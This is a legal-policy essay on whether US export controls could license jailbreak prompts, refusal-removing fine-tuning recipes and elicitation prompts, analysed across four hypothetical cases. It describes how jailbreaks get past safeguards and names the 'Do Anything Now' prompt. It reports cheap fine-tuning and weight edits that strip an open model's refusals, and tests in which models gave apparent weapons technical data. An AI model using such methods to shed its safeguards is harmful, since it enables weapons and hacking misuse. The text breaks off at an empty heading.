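# Can jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning recipes be regulated like dual-use technical data?

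## Jailbreaks, fine-tuning recipes and the rules on exporting know-how

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain things abroad. Most of those things are goods, such as missiles, advanced chips and machine tools, but the controls also cover know-how. An American engineer who emails a weapons drawing to a colleague overseas may need a licence, just as a firm that ships the weapon does.

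Jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning recipes and elicitation prompts are a newer kind of know-how, consisting of texts, data files and short programs that change what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will do, sometimes by getting past the developer's protections. People post them on social media, describe them in academic papers and pass them on privately. Because the strongest models can help find holes in software or explain how to make a weapon, a government might want to treat some of this material as it treats the weapons drawing. The United States has already applied export law to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 order to the developer Anthropic about who could use two models. The order did not address sharing ways around their safeguards.

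### Safeguards and the ways around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers usually use several together. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts them by where they act. Some screen or rewrite the user's prompt before the model processes it. Others are trained into the model, partly using human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. The rest are software around the model that monitors it in use.

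Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a stack for one model, Claude Fable 5. Besides training the model to decline harmful requests, the company runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block the response when a request or output looks like a harmful hacking task. It set them to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. It also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. No single layer is perfect, and the company relies on the combination.

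A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) explains that the user typically wraps a forbidden request in additional text, and the model then answers a request it would otherwise have refused. Hayum calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal in this sense, since it worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic uses a less demanding definition, under which a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour. Anthropic's definition is probably better for a regulator, because a prompt that unlocked all of a model's hacking ability and nothing else would be dangerous enough to regulate.

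Developers respond to jailbreaks by attacking their own models and training them to withstand the attacks. This training needs specific examples of failure, so it tends to lag behind the attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. But when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can often block a specific jailbreak after learning of it, so a jailbreak can stop working in a way that a weapons drawing cannot.

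An elicitation prompt draws more ability out of a model, whether or not a safeguard is in the way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "elicitation" for a wider set of methods. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or split a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, and software that guides the model through repeated attempts. The Institute cites research that found the gains from such methods to be comparable to using five to twenty times more computing power in training. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of these techniques, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. The Institute's purpose is defensive, since a tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from it. But an attacker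 could use the same prompts, and they may contain nothing that looks harmful.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra data to adapt it to a task. A fine-tuning recipe is the data, settings and code for doing this, and the recipes that worry governments make a model stop refusing harmful requests. How much such a recipe achieves depends on the recipient's access to the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's interface, and the developer can see what they do, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file of weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Anyone who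 runs the weights on their own machine can also leave out the filters that sit outside the model, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which the recipe removes.

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about one percent. In the article's own tests, two models already stripped of their safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests. Stripping sometimes makes a model less capable, and the article treats the newest and largest open models as an unsettled case. It also notes that a person can remove refusals without training data by editing the weights directly, and that stripped models circulate on the same public repositories as the originals. A fine-tuning recipe is therefore one of several ways to get a stripped model, and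 many people who want such a model can download one.

### The two licensing regimes

Fergusson and Kerr (2021) identify three main statutes behind American export control in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress. They list weapons, nuclear materials, and "dual-use" goods and technology among the restricted items. The regulations that matter most for AI know-how are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use ones.

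The ITAR rest on the Arms Export Control Act, which authorises the President to designate defence articles and defence services. The designated items make up the United States Munitions List. Unless the regulations provide otherwise, exporting a listed item requires a licence, except for certain exports by or for the US government. The State Department runs the system and must weigh, among other things, whether an export would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or support international terrorism. In the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code, a wilful violation carried up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The regulations also control "technical data", which can take the form of blueprints, plans or instructions for a defence article.

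The Commerce Department regulates exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item is dual-use if it has civilian uses and also uses related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, so information is itself something a person can export.

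The chapter also defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term covers sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status, as well as any foreign company or government. A professor in Boston who explains a controlled process to a visiting student from overseas has therefore exported it, but explaining it to a US citizen there would not be an export. Because the definition does not consider how dangerous the information is in a given person's hands, it does not cover a harmful recipe that one American sends to another when both are in Ohio.

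An exporter determines whether it needs a licence in stages. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the first stage, which is to determine whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Published information and information that arises from fundamental research are excluded if they meet certain conditions, which matter a great deal. Information that does not meet the regulations' definition of technology is also excluded. If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items with code numbers. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list go into a residual class, EAR99. BIS can also give an item a temporary classification while it decides where the item belongs.

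BIS warns readers not to assume that an item subject to the EAR needs an export licence. The licence requirement comes from other parts of the regulations and can depend on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Most EAR99 goods can be exported to most countries without a licence. Anyone who wanted to require licences for jailbreaks under the EAR would therefore have to show that a jailbreak is subject to the regulations, and then identify an existing or new licence requirement that applies to it.

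Export controls presumably cover information because a buyer with the full drawings and competent staff can make the item at home, so controlling only the finished item would achieve little. Congress's statement of policy for dual-use controls, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". Its listed purposes include keeping items from use in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, in terrorism, and in activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure. The last is fairly close to the worry about AI-assisted hacking. But the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy. Congress also acknowledged that one country's controls generally work less well on items widely available from foreign sources,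 which weakens the case for requiring a license to export text that is already on foreign websites.

### What the First Amendment adds

Requiring a licence for a text, unlike requiring one for a machine tool, may raise a question of free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It restrains the government, not private firms, so Anthropic may ban a customer for jailbreaking its models, but the government may be unable to punish that customer for describing how. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of the legal risks facing AI regulation. The protection covers academic work as well as political argument, but not some uses of words, such as defamation.

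American courts are especially wary of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens, for instance by requiring a licence to publish. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom. Mark and Scher write that courts will presume a "classic" prior restraint, an outright government ban on publishing, to be unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more tolerant of what they call administrative prior restraints, such as a scheme under which a developer seeks approval, with procedural protections, before releasing a model. An export licence for a jailbreak would resemble both kinds, because it would require administrative approval to share a piece of writing.

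Courts apply strict scrutiny to most limits based on what the speech says. The government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly drawn to serve it, and laws seldom survive. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many rules that pursue some other aim and burden speech only incidentally. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. If a jailbreak prompt is an explanation addressed to readers, a ban on posting it looks like a limit based on content. If it is closer to functional code, which a court considers for what it makes a machine do rather than what it tells a reader, the government can argue for intermediate scrutiny.

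### Four cases

Jailbreaks, recipes and elicitation prompts reach other people in very different ways, and a rule that covers one may not cover another. The following four acts, each by a person in the United States, raise different legal questions.

In Case A, the simplest, someone posts a jailbreak prompt on a public website, where anyone in the world can read it and paste it into a model. A pseudonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator did something similar with Claude Fable 5, posting screenshots of an apparent bypass on X. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, so a licensing official might first have to decide whether the text was a jailbreak. Publishing information removes it from export control, even though the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published after the model's return gives already public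 techniques the highest score for how easily an attacker can obtain them.

In case B, a university researcher posts a preprint that describes an attack method and includes the code to run it. CNAS treats openly publishing a technique as a lesser degree of spread than openly publishing a prompt. This is sensible because a reader of the technique still has work to do before a model answers anything, but working code removes much of that work. The paper is also ordinary research, and it shows developers what they need to fix. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has published an attack method of this sort.

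Case C looks most like a traditional export. A person privately sends a fine-tuning package to someone abroad, knowing who the recipient is and which country they are in. The package removes refusals from an open-weight model that the recipient has already downloaded, and the model's developer cannot patch that copy. Yet the package contains only the means of changing a freely available file, with no weapon design and none of the developer's secrets.

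In Case D, a company sells a set of elicitation prompts that makes a model better at finding software flaws but involves no jailbreak. Anyone may subscribe, so a bank's security team and a criminal gang could buy the same prompts. Anthropic faces this difficulty in its own safeguards. It treats the search for flaws that other available models can already find as low-risk, because defenders gain so much from it, but it aims to block the search for flaws that those models would miss. A prompt set like this might move a model from the first kind of search to the second without getting past any safeguard.

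Here, licensing an act means forbidding it until an official gives permission. Which of these four acts could the state license, and under what rule?

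## Whether a jailbreak or a recipe meets the legal definition of controlled information

Export rules generally control information because it relates to a controlled item. A weapons drawing, for example, needs a licence because the weapon is on a control list. To control a jailbreak or a fine-tuning recipe in the same way, an official would have to identify the controlled item that the text helps someone make or operate, and the obvious candidate is the AI model.

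### Technical data under the ITAR

An exporter starts with the State Department's rules, the ITAR, because the Commerce Department's rules don't cover information that the Munitions List specifically names. The ITAR defines technical data in § 120.33, quoted here from the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The main part of the definition covers information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing" or upkeep of "defense articles", or for modifying them. Other parts cover classified information about listed military items and software "directly related to defense articles". The only part that doesn't require a listed item covers inventions under a government secrecy order, and a jailbreak that people pass around online is unlikely to be one of those. The definition excludes general scientific principles that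 schools and universities commonly teach, and basic descriptions of what a defence article does.

A jailbreak for a commercial chatbot is information about operating the chatbot, so it can be technical data only if the chatbot is a defence article. The US government has not treated commercial models as defence articles. When it added AI model weights to a control list in January 2025, it used the Commerce Department's list rather than the State Department's list of defence articles.

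Military AI is different because the system itself may be a defence article. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* mentions targeting modules and autonomous surveillance platforms already in service, and raises the question of whether their algorithms, training data and weights are technical data. If a targeting module is on the Munitions List, a prompt that gets past its safeguards is information about operating a defence article, much like a page from its manual.

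The State Department could also add a commercial model to the list. Section 120.3 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows it to designate an article that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage", if the Defense Department agrees. Jailbreaks for that model might then qualify as technical data. But almost every export of the model's own technical data would need a licence too, which is a heavy burden to impose to control its jailbreaks. Under a note to the same section, the intended use of an article does not by itself determine whether the ITAR apply, so a prompt does not become technical data just because the recipient wants help with a weapon.

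### Technology under the EAR

The EAR's definition is easier to meet. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* keeps the statute's core definition, which covers information "necessary for" the development, production or use of "an item", and adds activities such as operating, installing or repairing it. The information can take any form, including a conversation or a blueprint, and the item need not be military or even sensitive. A commercial AI model is software, technology or a mixture of the two, so information necessary for operating it could count as technology.

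Whether a jailbreak is necessary for operating a model is debatable. The model runs without it, which suggests that it is not. But someone who wants an exploit that the model would normally refuse to write may need the jailbreak, so a regulator could call it necessary for that kind of operation. An elicitation prompt is harder to call necessary, because the model will often do the same task without it, but less well.

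In the preamble to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS said that whether the owner would readily share a technology with competitors is a fairly reliable test of whether the EAR cover it. BIS was explaining an exclusion for non-proprietary descriptions of systems. A company that sells access to its prompts would probably not give them to a rival, whereas a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak gives it to everyone.

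A prompt might instead be software. BIS defines a program as a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in or convertible into a form that a computer can execute. A prompt contains instructions, and a computer converts it into numbers before the model processes it. This reading seems strained, though, because a prompt is normally the input to a program, like a search query. The training script in a fine-tuning recipe is software under any reading. Recipes therefore fit the legal definition more clearly than prompts do, regardless of which is more dangerous.

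Meeting the definition of technology does not create a licence requirement. The Commerce Control List controls technology mostly through the General Technology Note (reproduced by the University of Washington), which applies to technology "required" for the development, production or use of items on the list. "Required" is narrower than "necessary". When commenters asked BIS in 2016 to use "required" in the definition of technology as well, it refused because some technology subject to the EAR is not on the list. That unlisted technology is EAR99, the residual class that seldom needs a licence.

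Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using methods A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer needs all five methods to make the controlled product.

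Applying this test to a jailbreak requires a listed AI model and a controlled characteristic that the jailbreak helps the model achieve. The list briefly contained an entry for AI models.

### The control on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to control the weights of certain advanced closed models. In BIS's numbering, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, so BIS classed the weights as a kind of know-how. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of refusal. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control did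 not cover open-weight models or closed models below the threshold.

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce it.

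BIS formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and added that it had never enforced it. Many accounts date the rescission to May 2025 because of the press release, but a press release does not remove an entry from the regulations, and Pillsbury describes companies as having to judge the risk themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 is gone. The firm's summary of the new rule describes controls on chips and on data centres that supply computing power to companies based in China and some other countries, but mentions no new entry for weights.

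The government can restrict a model that has no such entry. It did so in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, which HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. That order covered two models and did not add AI models in general to the list. Without an entry for the model, a recipe for altering it is EAR99 at most, unless another entry covers the recipe.

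The old entry would probably not have covered many recipes anyway. The recipes that cause most concern work on open-weight models, which the rule excluded. For closed models, the controlled characteristic was the amount of computing used in training. A jailbreak adds nothing to that amount, and a small fine-tuning run adds too little to be what takes a model past 10²⁶ operations. The recipe therefore resembles neither D nor E in BIS's example.

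BIS could cover recipes with a different kind of entry, one listing models that give detailed help with biological weapons and do not refuse. A recipe that turned an ordinary model into one of these would be peculiarly responsible for the controlled behaviour. BIS's rules already allow controls based on function, without a numerical threshold. Its example is an aircraft specially designed for military use, where any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military is required technology, however minor. Under a note to the definition of technology, modifying an item's design also creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design belongs to that new item. In 2016 BIS illustrated this with a civil aircraft switch that a company adapts for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, while the extra technology that makes the switch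 military gets the stricter one. A recipe that removes a model's refusals is extra technology in the same sense.

Prompts would be harder to cover in this way, since a jailbreak operates an existing model and does not produce a new one. If an entry controls technology for the "use" of an item, BIS requires the information to cover all six activities in its definition of use: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A jailbreak prompt covers operation at most, so BIS would have to write an entry that controlled technology for "operation" alone, as some entries for other products control single activities.

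The government would also have to define the model precisely. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, says control lists identify items by technical specifications. The computing power used in training is fairly easy to specify, but refusal is a matter of degree, and the measured rate depends on which requests the tester tries. An exporter would need to know how often a model must comply with such requests before it is controlled. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight.

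### Prompts and data that contain controlled information

A prompt can also be controlled because of the information it contains. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) examines tests in which specialists try to get biological weapons information out of a model. The EAR already control non-public information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus and ricin. The ITAR cover information about biological agents modified for military purposes. Prompts, test protocols and reports of results can contain such information, and sharing them with a foreign colleague in the same American office would then be an export.

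Their examples include a Canadian researcher who designs prompts to elicit instructions for making ricin. The amount of information in the prompt matters. If the researcher only asks for the instructions, the prompt contains almost no information about ricin, but if the researcher supplies the first half of a non-public process and asks the model to complete it, the prompt contains a good deal. Most jailbreaks, especially universal ones, are closer to the first kind.

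Fine-tuning data is more likely to meet the definition. It often consists of sample questions with the desired answers, and if the aim is to make a model better at answering questions about weapons, those answers may themselves be controlled technology. If the aim is only to stop the model from refusing, the samples don't have to be about weapons.

Under the EAR, exporters can send certain biological technologies without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. The ITAR have no comparable route for biological agents. Rules of this kind already affect people who look for jailbreaks in order to fix them. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first authorisation can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations for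 such testing.

### Controlled information in the model's answer

A chatbot's answer may be controlled information even if the prompt is harmless. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff includes two former State Department lawyers, makes this argument in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. Both definitions of controlled information depend on what the information is for, and neither requires a human author. A missile schematic from a chatbot could therefore be technical data, just as one from an engineer would be.

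The Institute tested models from four leading US developers, working with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which rules applied to particular items. They asked the models straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of defence articles on the Munitions List. Every model gave information in at least one category that, in their judgement, would probably count as technical data.

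The test shows that the problem is plausible, but not how large it is. The Institute presents the result as a proof of concept and did not measure how often the models gave such answers. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct. The Institute has not said which categories it tested, because it does not want to help others get round the ITAR. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how detailed or accurate the answers were. The State Department has not ruled on the answers either.

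The Institute infers that a determined user with jailbreaks would get much more, which is probably right. But if a plain question can produce technical data, users don't always need a jailbreak, and a rule against sharing jailbreaks would leave the data available to anyone who asks such a question.

If an answer is controlled, somebody must be responsible for exporting it. For a closed model, the Institute thinks the strongest case is for treating the company that developed and deployed it as the exporter. A user in China who asks the question is the recipient. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install, so it controls the export, though imperfectly. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government need not prove intent or carelessness, so a user's jailbreak "would not automatically absolve the developer".

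The argument is serious but not settled. Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the Institute wrote. A developer could also cite BIS's 2016 comments on a person who takes controlled technology from a database and releases it. BIS said the grounds for holding someone else liable included conspiracy and putting the technology in the database knowing that the person would later release it unlawfully. A developer might argue that a jailbreaker is like that person and that the developer had no such knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the developer built a system that composes new answers and offered it to the public. People also dispute whether using a model remotely counts as a release. BIS has long held that giving foreign users access to hosted software is not an export if they get no code or controlled technology, as the law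 firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In the Institute's view, the law puts pressure on the developer, but a person who shares a jailbreak does not export anything by doing so. An American who obtains technical data from a model and emails it abroad is an exporter under the ordinary rules, whether or not they used a jailbreak to get it.

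### Jailbreaks as access information

A jailbreak resembles a stolen password, since both let people reach something the owner tried to keep from them. Export law sometimes regulates passwords. Under § 734.19 of the EAR, a person may need authorisation to pass on "access information" if the technology or software it opens would itself need authorisation and the person has "knowledge" that passing it on would result in an unauthorised release.

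BIS created this rule in 2016 alongside a new exemption for encrypted files, which lets a company send controlled technology across borders without a licence if it encrypts the file well enough and meets certain other conditions. The exemption would be easy to abuse if the company could then freely send the key. BIS first proposed including keys in the definition of technology. Commenters objected that a key is not technology, and worried that BIS would control keys as items in their own right. BIS agreed and tied the control on the key to whatever the key decrypts.

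The definition of access information reflects this origin. It covers information that "allows access to encrypted technology or encrypted software in an unencrypted form", such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. The ITAR's version, § 120.55, likewise applies to encrypted technical data. A jailbreak decrypts nothing, because neither trained refusals nor filters encrypt the model's answers. It also differs from a key because there is no existing file to check for controlled information; the model writes something new, which depends on the next question.

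BIS could remove the word "encrypted" from the definition, but the rule would still apply only if the material behind the safeguard needed export authorisation. Much of what jailbreaks unlock, such as abuse or instructions for ordinary crimes, is not on any export list. The sender would also have to know that the jailbreak would release controlled material. That would be easy to show if someone sent a jailbreak to a foreign missile engineer and discussed the missile, but much harder if someone posted it publicly and only suspected that one of thousands of readers would misuse it.

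A neighbouring provision, § 734.15(b), is wider in that it also covers acts that don't involve encryption. As set out in BIS's *Release*, it requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of controlled technology, "through use of 'access information' or otherwise". BIS has also explained that the paragraph has no knowledge requirement, so someone who uses access information to transfer controlled technology can be liable without knowing that it was controlled.

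If an American uses a jailbreak in front of a visiting foreign engineer and the model displays a controlled manufacturing process, the American may well have caused a release. But that liability comes from using the jailbreak, and someone who only wrote or shared it is less directly connected to the release. If nobody ever uses it to obtain controlled information, no release has occurred.

### Exports for a known weapons programme

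The EAR also have "catch-all" controls that do not depend on the list, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains how these could apply to AI. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 forbid exporting any US-origin commodity, software or technology without a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it, directly or indirectly, for certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes. The government introduced them in the early 1990s because widely available goods can still be useful to a weapons programme.

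Knowledge here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. An exporter who notices warning signs must resolve them before going ahead. BIS can also inform a person that a particular transaction carries this risk, and the person then needs a licence even if the item would not otherwise require one.

These provisions fit some private transfers well. A fine-tuning package that includes code is software, so they can cover it even though it is not on the list. The sender needs a licence if they know that the recipient wants the altered model to help make a nerve agent. The provisions less clearly cover a bare prompt, because it would first have to qualify as technology or software.

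They also cover only certain purposes. The sections that CSET describes concern nuclear, missile, chemical and biological programmes, not ordinary hacking. Other rules depend on the recipient. The Entity List, for example, restricts exports to named foreign organisations, so sending one of them even a recipe that isn't on a control list might require a licence.

### Help from US persons

Section 744.6 regulates what people do, regardless of what they send. It forbids a "US person" to support weapons of mass destruction programmes without authorisation. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States, so it would cover the person acting in each of the four cases. "Support" is very broad and includes making a shipment easier and performing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the programme.

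This is the only route of these that clearly works when the information is already public. CSET notes that the section applies even if the software is foreign or open source, or the underlying research is published. A person who guides a foreign laboratory through jailbreaking a model to design a pathogen could violate it, even if every prompt is on a public website.

CSET also argues that the section raises no problem of prior restraint, because it controls a person's activities rather than the information they release. That distinction is convincing when the activity is a consultant's months of work on a foreign missile, but weaker when the whole activity is sending someone a piece of text.

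The section's breadth also creates a problem for testers. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an American safety researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards a biological weapon has assisted in designing one. They think not, since testing a model in good faith is quite different from building a weapon. But they want BIS to confirm this, because researchers may otherwise avoid the work for fear of prison. Accounts differ on how far the rule reaches inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as covering support anywhere, while CSET says export controls do not cover activities that take place wholly within the country and involve no foreign person.

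In December 2022 Congress gave BIS the power to extend controls of this kind to support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. That power could cover some help with state hacking, which the rules on weapons of mass destruction do not cover. CSET suggests it as an option when officials cannot write a clear technical threshold for AI systems. When CSET wrote, the Biden administration had not said how it would use the power.

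The ITAR similarly require an American to get authorisation before providing a "defence service", which includes assisting or training a foreign person in developing, producing or using a defence article. CSET notes that this applies even if the AI technology involved is uncontrolled. Someone who used a jailbroken chatbot to help a foreign company improve a listed missile would be providing such a service. Sharing a general jailbreak with the same company is less clearly a defence service, because the help concerns the chatbot rather than the missile.

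### Classifying the four cases

The results below show how the definitions apply to each act before considering the exclusions for published information and research, which may remove some of these acts from the rules altogether.

The publicly posted jailbreak prompt in Case A is not technical data, because a commercial chatbot is not a defence article. It might count as technology for operating the chatbot, but it would then be EAR99. It is not access information. The catch-all controls normally do not apply either, because the poster does not know of a particular weapons programme that will use the prompt. The poster needs a licence only in unusual circumstances, such as when the prompt includes non-public details of how to make a listed toxin.

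The code in the Case B researcher's preprint is software, so it falls within the EAR more clearly than a prompt does. It is probably EAR99, unless one of the control list's entries for hacking tools covers it. Showing a draft to a foreign co-author before publication could be a deemed export, but that seldom requires a licence for EAR99 material. This could change if the researcher tested the attack with questions about dangerous pathogens and the draft includes the model's answers.

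Case C, the fine-tuning package sent privately abroad, is clearly an export. But neither the original open-weight model nor the altered one is on the list, so the package is also EAR99. Whether the sender needs a licence depends almost entirely on the recipient. The sender would need one if they knew the package was for a biological weapons project, and probably if the recipient were on the Entity List, but not if the recipient were a hobbyist in France.

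The prompt set in Case D perhaps fits the definition of technology better than any of the other prompts, because the company sells it as know-how for getting more out of a model and presumably keeps it from competitors. It too is EAR99 unless an entry for hacking tools applies. If a criminal gang subscribes, the weapons-related controls do not cover its ordinary hacking. The company must look into warning signs that a customer is on a restricted list or working on a weapon of mass destruction, but a gang posing as a small security firm may show no such signs.

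## The exclusion for published information and its exceptions

Even a text that meets the EAR's definition of technology falls outside the regulations once someone has published it. This exclusion probably covers most well-known jailbreaks, because people post them where anyone can read them. But it has two exceptions, for encryption software and for files used to make guns, and a government that wanted to license jailbreaks could try to add a third.

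### What counts as published under the EAR

The general rule is in paragraph (a) of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The paragraph gives five examples:

- subscriptions that any individual can buy or obtain
- libraries and other collections open to the public
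- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend
- public dissemination in any other form, including posting on a website open to the public
- sending work to co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or certain researchers, with the intention that it will become public if accepted

The paragraph applies regardless of how dangerous the information is or how many people read it. When BIS adopted this wording in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the post to stay up. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS still confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. A person therefore needs no export licence to post unclassified technology online, even if it was previously secret, unless one of the exceptions applies.

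Another commenter pointed out that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws cover such cases. If an employee leaks a company's private collection of jailbreaks onto a public website, the company may be able to sue, but the collection is apparently no longer subject to the EAR.

The phrase about further dissemination matters more for people who attach conditions when they share. BIS says copyright is not a relevant restriction, so an author can keep the copyright in a prompt and it can still count as published. A promise to keep the prompt confidential presumably is a relevant restriction.

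### The ITAR and permission to publish

The ITAR use "public domain" to mean information that is published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight channels, whatever its copyright status. Section 120.34, reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, lists these channels, which include bookshops, open subscriptions, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and periodicals with second-class mailing privileges. The list does not mention the internet. One channel, public release in any form, could cover a website, but only if the relevant government department has first approved the release.

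People disagree about whether this list covers material on the internet. The University of Washington's guidance, *Public Domain (ITAR)*, includes websites without access controls. Clif Burns reported on Export Law Blog in 2015 that the State Department had refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain because the section did not name the internet. Burns objected that the section does name public libraries, which have internet terminals.

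The underlying dispute is over whether the first person to post technical data needs permission. If the ITAR worked like the EAR, an engineer could put a missile drawing in the public domain by posting it. The State Department considers the posting itself an export, so in its view the engineer needs approval first, and a drawing posted without approval remains controlled.

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to write this view into the regulations. It would have replaced the old list with a general definition close to the EAR's, which covered posting on public websites. But technical data would not have counted as public domain unless the person releasing it had approval from the State Department, the Defense Department's security review office, the relevant government contracting body or another authorized official. The proposal also defined making technical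 data available on the internet as an export. The Department said the approval requirement was "not new" and only made an existing rule explicit.

The prohibition would have been narrower for people who reposted technical data already online, who would have violated it only if they knew that the original release was unauthorised. The Department added that it could tell someone that a release was unauthorised, after which that person could not lawfully pass the data on.

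Burns thought this was unworkable. Someone who finds a picture of a fighter jet online can't tell whether an official approved it, or even which officials had the power to approve it. It was also unclear whether "knowledge" would include failing to check. Defence companies would have had to review everything they had ever posted about their own products.

BIS also received thirty comments against the proposal during its own rulemaking, and replied that they concerned the ITAR, not the EAR. In 2016 the State Department postponed the new definition and planned to propose another. The old list was still in force in 2020, when it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations under its former section number (*§ 120.11 Public domain*, 2020). CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 120.34*, checked in February 2026, has the same list.

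The Department did not adopt its 2015 text, but the dispute remained unsettled because the Department had claimed that it could already require authorisation before publication. In 2020 BIS also described the ITAR as requiring authorisation before anyone posts technical data where foreigners can see it.

This disagreement matters little for an ordinary jailbreak, which is not technical data, but it matters more for the answers that people post alongside their jailbreaks. In the State Department's view, someone who posts a screenshot of a chatbot giving a non-public missile design needs approval before posting it. Posting an equally detailed answer about a dual-use machine tool would publish the information and end control under the EAR. If the chatbot only repeated what is in a public library, the missile information is already in the public domain, but the user may have no easy way to find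 that out.

### Encryption software

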